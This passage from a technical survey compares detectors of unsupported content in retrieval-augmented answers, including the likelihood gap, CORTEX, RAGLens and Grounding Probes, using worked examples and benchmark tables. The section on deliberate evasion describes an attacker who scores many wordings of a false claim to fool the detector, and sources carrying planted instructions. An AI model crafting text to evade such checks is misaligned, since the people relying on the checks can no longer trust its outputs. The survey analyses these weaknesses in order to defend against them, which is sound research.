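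The judge's result is less conclusive. Adding perplexity and length lowered its AUC from 0.853 to 0.798, though a good way of combining scores would ignore unhelpful additions. The drop may therefore come from the classifier used to combine the scores, and the gap might still be useful with a different one. On TofuEval, adding the measurements lowered the judge's AUC from 0.881 to 0.851, and on RAGBench no checker improved significantly.

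### Where dependence and support differ

Text can depend on its source without being supported by it, and vice versa. The table extends the clinic example with invented probabilities. The "one removed" column uses the passage whose removal gives the largest drop.

| Words in the answer | All passages | One removed | No passages | Largest drop | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon", stated in one passage | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.40 |
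| "France", supported and in model memory | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "Lyon", stated in two passages | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.40 |
| "forty beds", baseless but close to the topic | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| "Nice", a contradiction | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0 | −1.61 |

"France" causes a false alarm because the scorer can predict this known fact almost as well without the source. The RAGBench result is at most indirect evidence of this problem. A direct test would first have the scorer answer each question without the passages, then compare the gaps for supported answers to the questions it got right with the gaps for those it got wrong.

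**Duplicated support.** When two passages name Lyon, removing either one has little effect, so the largest drop is small even though the source matters. Duplication doesn't affect the gap, because its second pass removes both copies. In their study of long documents, Yuan and colleagues found a second copy of a needed fact for 19.5% of the test questions in one collection, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports.

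ContextCite sometimes removes both copies at once, but it divides the credit between them. In the same study, the listed passage received about a third of the score it would get for a fact without copies. Yuan and colleagues also built a program that looks for copies and hides them together. For three models, more answers stayed correct after hiding one place than after hiding every known copy, and the program closed 78% of that gap. Bouke's data do not identify duplicated facts, so we can't tell how many of his detector's errors come from duplication.

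**Topic priming.** An invented detail can go undetected because the source makes its subject more likely. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a review praises a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and the answer adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The source probably makes the restaurant's name and "happy hour" much more likely, which would raise the sentence's average even if the invented times became no more likely. Priming may affect the times less because both passes include the answer's earlier mention of the happy hour. Bouke's results for baseless additions do not separate details like these from ones unrelated to the source.

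**Contradictions.** The gap for "Nice" is negative, so the detector ranks the word as highly suspicious. The largest drop loses this information because removing the passage about Lyon gives a drop of −1.61, but removing an irrelevant passage gives 0, so the maximum is 0. Divergence has no sign. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) similarly notes that mutual information, the average of PMI over all outcomes, measures the amount of dependence but not its direction, which only the PMI of particular outcomes shows.

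Using all the measurements, Bouke's classifier had an AUC of 0.777 for contradictions and 0.770 for baseless additions. He does not report results for the gap alone on each type, so whether its sign is useful remains untested. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses a signed comparison for descriptions of images. Besides replacing the image with a black one, it flips the image from left to right. After the flip, a correct statement that something is on the left becomes false and should lose probability, while an incorrect one becomes true and should gain it.

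The sign does not help if a contradiction reuses the source's words. One of Niu and colleagues' passages recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer said the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. Both numbers are in the source, which probably made them more likely. Tang and colleagues describe a similar error, in which a summary calls the current fleet over budget when the speakers meant its replacement. Their labels include error types, so a researcher could test whether the gap misses these errors more often than others.

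### Deliberate evasion and false sources

Bouke designed the detector for an honest model that occasionally drifts from its source, and did not test it on text written to evade detection. He notes that a writer could borrow enough from a passage to make an unsupported sentence depend on it, but argues that this would also bring the sentence closer to being supported. However, a writer could quote most of a sentence accurately and change one number, leaving it unsupported while hardly lowering the average.

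An attacker who knows the scorer could score many wordings of a false claim and keep the one with the largest gap. Nandwani and colleagues' decoding method already chooses words partly by their PMI, so such an attack is feasible. Keeping the scorer secret would make this harder, but different models often give similar scores, so a wording that fools one scorer may also fool another.

The method fails when an answer repeats a false source, even if no one is trying to evade detection, but showing the passage at least lets a reader question it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on sources with planted instructions meant to control the answer, and it ranked the planted text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. The high score identified the cause of the bad answer, but a detector would have counted it as support.

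Detecting a false passage requires evidence from other sources. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares claims across several sources and runs further searches on the highest-ranked claims, adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "retraction" to the query. An entailment model then checks whether the new passages contradict the claim. A website's reputation can break a tie between similar claims but cannot outweigh agreement among several sources.

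## 2026: Comparing a model's internal states with and without the source

The likelihood gap measures a source's effect on a token as one number, the change in the token's log-probability. Before computing a probability, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state for every token, a list of several thousand numbers that combines the token with information from the preceding text. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's state. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) compare these hidden states with and without the source and train a classifier to identify unsupported tokens.

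A model computes a token's probability from its internal state one position earlier, before it has read the token, but CORTEX uses the state at the token's own position. If an answer places the clinic in Nice and the source places it in Lyon, this state can reflect the mismatch between the two names. PMI shows only that the source made "Nice" less likely.

### The difference vector and its correction

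The scorer reads the question, the source and the finished answer, and then the question and answer alone. For answer token i, CORTEX subtracts one final-layer state from the other:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with source) − hᵢ(without source)

This difference can be small for a well-supported token if earlier words of the answer have already given the fact away. CORTEX therefore estimates how much of the source's influence reached the token through those words. A model draws on earlier tokens by a mechanism called attention. The attention weight αᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly token i draws on token j when the source is present. With the sum running over all earlier answer tokens j,

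inheritedᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · Δhⱼ

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − inheritedᵢ

In this invented example, each state is a single number. The answer names Lyon, and adding the source changes that token's state by 4.0. The table shows two possible later tokens, and adding the source changes the state of each by only 0.5.

| Later token | Own difference | Attention to "Lyon" | Inherited | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
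| A second "Lyon" (supported) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| "forty" (baseless) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The two tokens have the same difference, but the correction separates them. The separation is less clear in real text, because an invented detail may also draw heavily on a supported name before it. CORTEX uses a classifier, a small neural network, to learn which patterns indicate an error. The classifier takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ as input and outputs a suspicion score sᵢ between 0 and 1. It could work out the inherited part from these two vectors, so the useful information is the summary of earlier tokens, and subtraction is only one way to supply that summary.

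### Smoothing over neighbouring tokens

Annotators mark errors as continuous spans, whereas the raw scores jump up and down from one word to the next. CORTEX smooths them by considering every possible labelling of the answer. Let zᵢ be 1 if token i is unsupported and 0 otherwise. The probability of a complete labelling is proportional to

Πᵢ φᵢ(zᵢ) · Πᵢ ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₊₁)

where φᵢ(1) = sᵢ and φᵢ(0) = 1 − sᵢ. The term ρ is p if two neighbours have the same label and 1 − p if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total probability of the labellings in which it is unsupported.

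For example, suppose an answer has two tokens with raw scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and p is 0.993, the value Furumai and colleagues chose for tokens. The labelling with both tokens unsupported has a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.993 = 0.357, and the one with both supported has a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.993 = 0.060. The two mixed labellings have a combined weight of 0.004. The smoothed scores are 0.86 and 0.85, so the second token now scores almost as high as the first.

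With this p, labels change after 0.7% of tokens on average. Supported text in RAGTruth turns into unsupported text at close to that rate, but unsupported text turns back into supported text after about 10% of its tokens. Strong smoothing can therefore extend the unsupported label past the end of an error. In one published example, it joined several separate errors into a single span that included supported words.

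### Results for single tokens

Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, with 900 test answers, and on HalluRAG, with 396. HalluRAG's questions come from Wikipedia, and some of its prompts contain irrelevant passages. HalluRAG labels whole sentences, so every word in a flagged sentence counts as unsupported, including the correct ones.

They report average precision as well as AUC because, when errors are rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. To calculate average precision, they rank the tokens from most to least suspicious. At each unsupported token, they find the share of tokens up to and including that one that are unsupported, then average these shares. If the only unsupported tokens are at ranks 1 and 3, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A random ranking has an average precision of about the overall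 share of unsupported tokens, which appears to be roughly 0.05 in the RAGTruth data and 0.27 in HalluRAG.

The main competing methods each process the answer once, with the source in the input. SAPLMA, a method from 2023, trains a classifier on hidden states from a middle layer. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGLens, which first converts hidden states into more interpretable features. RAGLens was designed for whole answers, but Furumai and colleagues adapted it to single tokens. The figures below use Qwen3-8B as the scorer.

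| Method | Passes | RAGTruth AUC | RAGTruth average precision | HalluRAG AUC | HalluRAG average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.469 | 0.050 | 0.493 | 0.266 |
| SAPLMA | 1 | 0.882 | 0.418 | 0.813 | 0.658 |
| RAGLens | 1 | 0.908 | 0.458 | 0.764 | 0.638 |
| CORTEX | 2 | 0.937 | 0.594 | 0.843 | 0.750 |

CORTEX also performed best on both collections with Llama and Mistral scorers. Token probability did slightly worse than chance, which fits Snel and Oh's finding that such signals hardly work after the first token of an error.

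The experiment has no PMI baseline, although the likelihood gap can be computed from the same two passes that produce the difference vectors. The results therefore can't show whether a vector of several thousand numbers works better than the single number it replaces. Bouke's results for the gap can't provide this comparison either, because he tested sentences from all three RAGTruth tasks.

### Where the gain comes from

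The next table adds CORTEX's components one at a time, again with Qwen on RAGTruth. For whole answers, CORTEX uses the highest token score.

| Method | Token AUC | Token average precision | Answer AUC | Answer average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.908 | 0.458 | 0.881 | 0.668 |
| Difference vector alone | 0.907 | 0.473 | 0.885 | 0.604 |
| With the correction for earlier tokens | 0.916 | 0.534 | 0.901 | 0.691 |
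| With smoothing as well | 0.937 | 0.594 | 0.908 | 0.760 |

The difference vector, the part that most directly implements the comparison, accounts for only 0.016 of CORTEX's 0.137 lead over RAGLens in token-level average precision. The correction and smoothing account for about 0.06 each. At the answer level, the difference vector alone has clearly lower average precision than RAGLens.

RAGLens is an imperfect control because it also processes the hidden states differently. SAPLMA is a better control because it uses unconverted hidden states and the same type of classifier network. The difference vector scores higher than SAPLMA by 0.025 in AUC and 0.055 in average precision. Some of this gap could be due to the choice of layer, since SAPLMA uses a middle layer and CORTEX uses the last.

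The correction for earlier tokens depends on the comparison, since it averages differences between the two passes. But it also gives the classifier information about the surrounding text, which the one-pass methods lack. Furumai and colleagues did not test whether an attention-weighted average of ordinary hidden states, taken only from the pass with the source, would help as much.

Smoothing works with any token scores, but the main comparison applied it only to CORTEX. In an appendix, Furumai and colleagues also smoothed the baselines' scores. These figures use a p of 0.995.

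| Collection and scorer | RAGLens AUC | CORTEX AUC | RAGLens average precision | CORTEX average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.569 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.506 | 0.594 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral | 0.927 | 0.924 | 0.528 | 0.547 |
| HalluRAG, Llama | 0.802 | 0.836 | 0.717 | 0.769 |
| HalluRAG, Qwen | 0.815 | 0.843 | 0.770 | 0.750 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral | 0.823 | 0.823 | 0.746 | 0.731 |

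On RAGTruth, CORTEX's average lead over RAGLens in average precision shrinks from 0.134 to 0.053, and RAGLens has the higher AUC with two of the three scorers. On HalluRAG, RAGLens has the higher average precision with two of the three. CORTEX still does better overall, but by much less than in the main results. Its largest remaining lead on RAGTruth is with Qwen, the scorer used in the ablation.

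### How one pass can register a mismatch

RAGLens uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. RAGLens takes each feature's highest value across the answer, because averaging would dilute it. It keeps the roughly 1,000 features that are most informative about the labels and adds up their separate effects to predict whether the answer contains an error.

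One feature in a Llama model responds to precise numbers that the source does not support. Xiong and colleagues tested it on a summary stating that eligibility for a military medal had been renewed from "January 1, 2021". The article gave January 1 without a year. The feature's activation on the date dropped when they added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023.

Another answer gave 245–250°F for the soft ball stage in candy making, but the passage gave that range for the firm ball stage. The feature was active on these numbers until Xiong and colleagues edited the passage to make the answer correct. PMI would probably miss this error, since the numbers come from the source.

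These are single cases, but they suggest why a classifier might not need the comparison. When the model reads both texts together, it can check the answer against the source in a single pass, and the classifier learns from labelled examples where in the hidden state to find the result. The feature's activation also dropped when Xiong and colleagues removed the passages about candy. Its value without a source would then be low whether the answer was right or wrong, so subtracting it would change little.

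### The Grounding Probe

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use an even simpler one-pass detector. An open model reads the source, question and finished response. The probe averages the hidden states of the n response tokens at a middle layer:

h = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ

It then standardises the numbers, compresses them to 512 values x, and applies logistic regression:

P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b)

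Here w and b are the weights and constant learned from labelled responses, and σ converts any number into a probability. Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on RAGTruth's full training set, with one label per response. On the test set, its AUC was 0.879, 0.884 and 0.894 with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B.

When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, the AUCs were only 0.418 to 0.728. They used one untuned prompt and asked about whole responses, and they treat the figures as a lower bound. The low scores therefore may not contradict Bouke's result, where the LLM judge did best. MiniCheck also did much worse in their test (0.663) than in Bouke's (0.831), perhaps because it is designed to check sentences but had to judge whole responses.

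Part of the probe's AUC comes from differences between groups of responses. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its test responses and Mistral-7B in 55.8%, so a probe that recognised a writer's style could rank many pairs correctly without checking the source. When AUC is calculated separately for each of the six writers and then averaged, the best probe's score falls from 0.894 to 0.857. Response length explains less of the AUC, since the best probe still scores 0.881 when compared only on responses of similar length, although length alone has an AUC of 0.664.

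Xiong and colleagues had tested RAGLens on other models' answers before Rathmayr and colleagues presented the use of a model other than the writer as new for this kind of probe. CORTEX also treats every answer as if a closed model had written it. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe does hold up well on unfamiliar writers, since leaving a writer out of the training data lowered AUC by no more than about 0.02.

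### Is the second pass still needed?

CORTEX's 0.937 is for ranking tokens from answers to questions, while the probe's 0.894 is for ranking whole responses from three tasks, so the higher score doesn't show that comparing states with and without the source works better. Both papers also report AUCs for whole answers to RAGTruth's questions, which are more comparable. The ranges cover the different scorers.

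| Detector | Passes | Training labels | AUC for answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 1 | answers to questions | 0.808–0.886 |
| Grounding Probe | 1 | responses from all three tasks | 0.858–0.870 |
| RAGLens | 1 | answers to questions | 0.881–0.901 |
| CORTEX | 2 | tokens in answers to questions | 0.891–0.908 |

CORTEX scores 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the probe, but RAGLens nearly matches it with one pass. With only 900 test answers, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance. The detectors also differ in their scorers, layers, classifiers and training data. CORTEX learns from token labels, which contain more information than one label per answer but are much scarcer.

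The choice of layer could matter as much as the number of passes. Rathmayr and colleagues found that reading the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the AUC by 0.054 to 0.078 in cross-validation. CORTEX reads the final layer, so its difference vectors might work better if taken from a middle layer. The pass with the source might also do so well at that layer that the pass without it adds nothing.

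Neither paper reports a direct test, which would train the same classifier on the same labels with four different inputs: the state with the source, the state without it, both states, and their difference. If both states did no better than the state with the source, the pass without the source would be unnecessary. The state without the source is an important control because a classifier may learn that certain content, such as general advice at the end of an answer, is often unsupported, without checking it against the source.

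Even a small gain could justify the second pass, which needs less computation than the first because it omits the source, usually the longest part of the input. For RAGTruth's questions, the average prompt is about 2.4 times as long as the answer. Obtaining the labels takes more resources than running the second pass.

### What a change in hidden states means without labels

Unlike PMI, a difference between hidden states has no sign, and its size is a poor guide to whether the source supports the text. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) gave three models questions with a relevant document, a misleading one, a random one or none, and compared the final-layer states just before the answer began. Relevant documents changed the state little, while random ones often changed it a lot.

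Much of the large change reflects the model's refusal to answer. With a random document, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma declined to answer 97.6% of the trivia questions that it could answer unaided. The base version declined only 3.8%, and its states barely shifted. Small changes can matter too, since a relevant document helped the tuned model correctly answer 65.2% of the questions it had failed without one. Yeh and Li measured only one position before the answer, so the changes may differ in size within the answer, where CORTEX measures them.

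The difference also depends on whether the source was in the scorer's training data. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with and without a Wikipedia passage and trained a classifier to predict whether the passage was old enough to be in the model's training data. Its AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Including changes in the output text and in next-token predictions added almost nothing to the classifier's performance. The older and newer passages may also differ in subject, although matching their topics more closely changed the AUC by less than 0.06 in the three models tested. A detector trained only on documents outside its scorer's training data might therefore behave differently on documents in that data, which the tests of CORTEX do not examine.

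*LUMINA* requires no training. It compares the scorer's next-token predictions given the retrieved documents with its predictions given random documents, and also measures how late in the model's layers the final prediction forms. It treats text as better supported when the two sets of predictions differ more and when the final prediction forms earlier. The paper describes SAPLMA, a trained detector, as an upper bound. On RAGTruth, LUMINA had a higher AUC than SAPLMA for answers from two Llama 2 models (0.765 against 0.651, and 0.857 against 0.834) and a lower one for answers from Mistral (0.769 against 0.807).

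However, SAPLMA is a poor measure of what labels can achieve, because in this test it read only the last token's state. RAGLens, a better one-pass detector that also uses labels, outperforms the label-free comparison. Xiong and colleagues report AUCs of 0.841 and 0.896 for it on answers from the same two Llama models.

That advantage shrinks or disappears when the task changes. A version of RAGLens trained on RAGTruth's questions had an AUC of 0.884 on other questions from the collection, but 0.708 on summaries and 0.661 on data-to-text writing. Another version, trained on a separate set of news summaries, scored 0.533 on RAGTruth as a whole, barely better than chance. The Grounding Probe transferred well to questions from another collection, with AUCs of 0.837 to 0.943, but scored only 0.643 to 0.704 on that collection's summaries, even though its training data included summaries.
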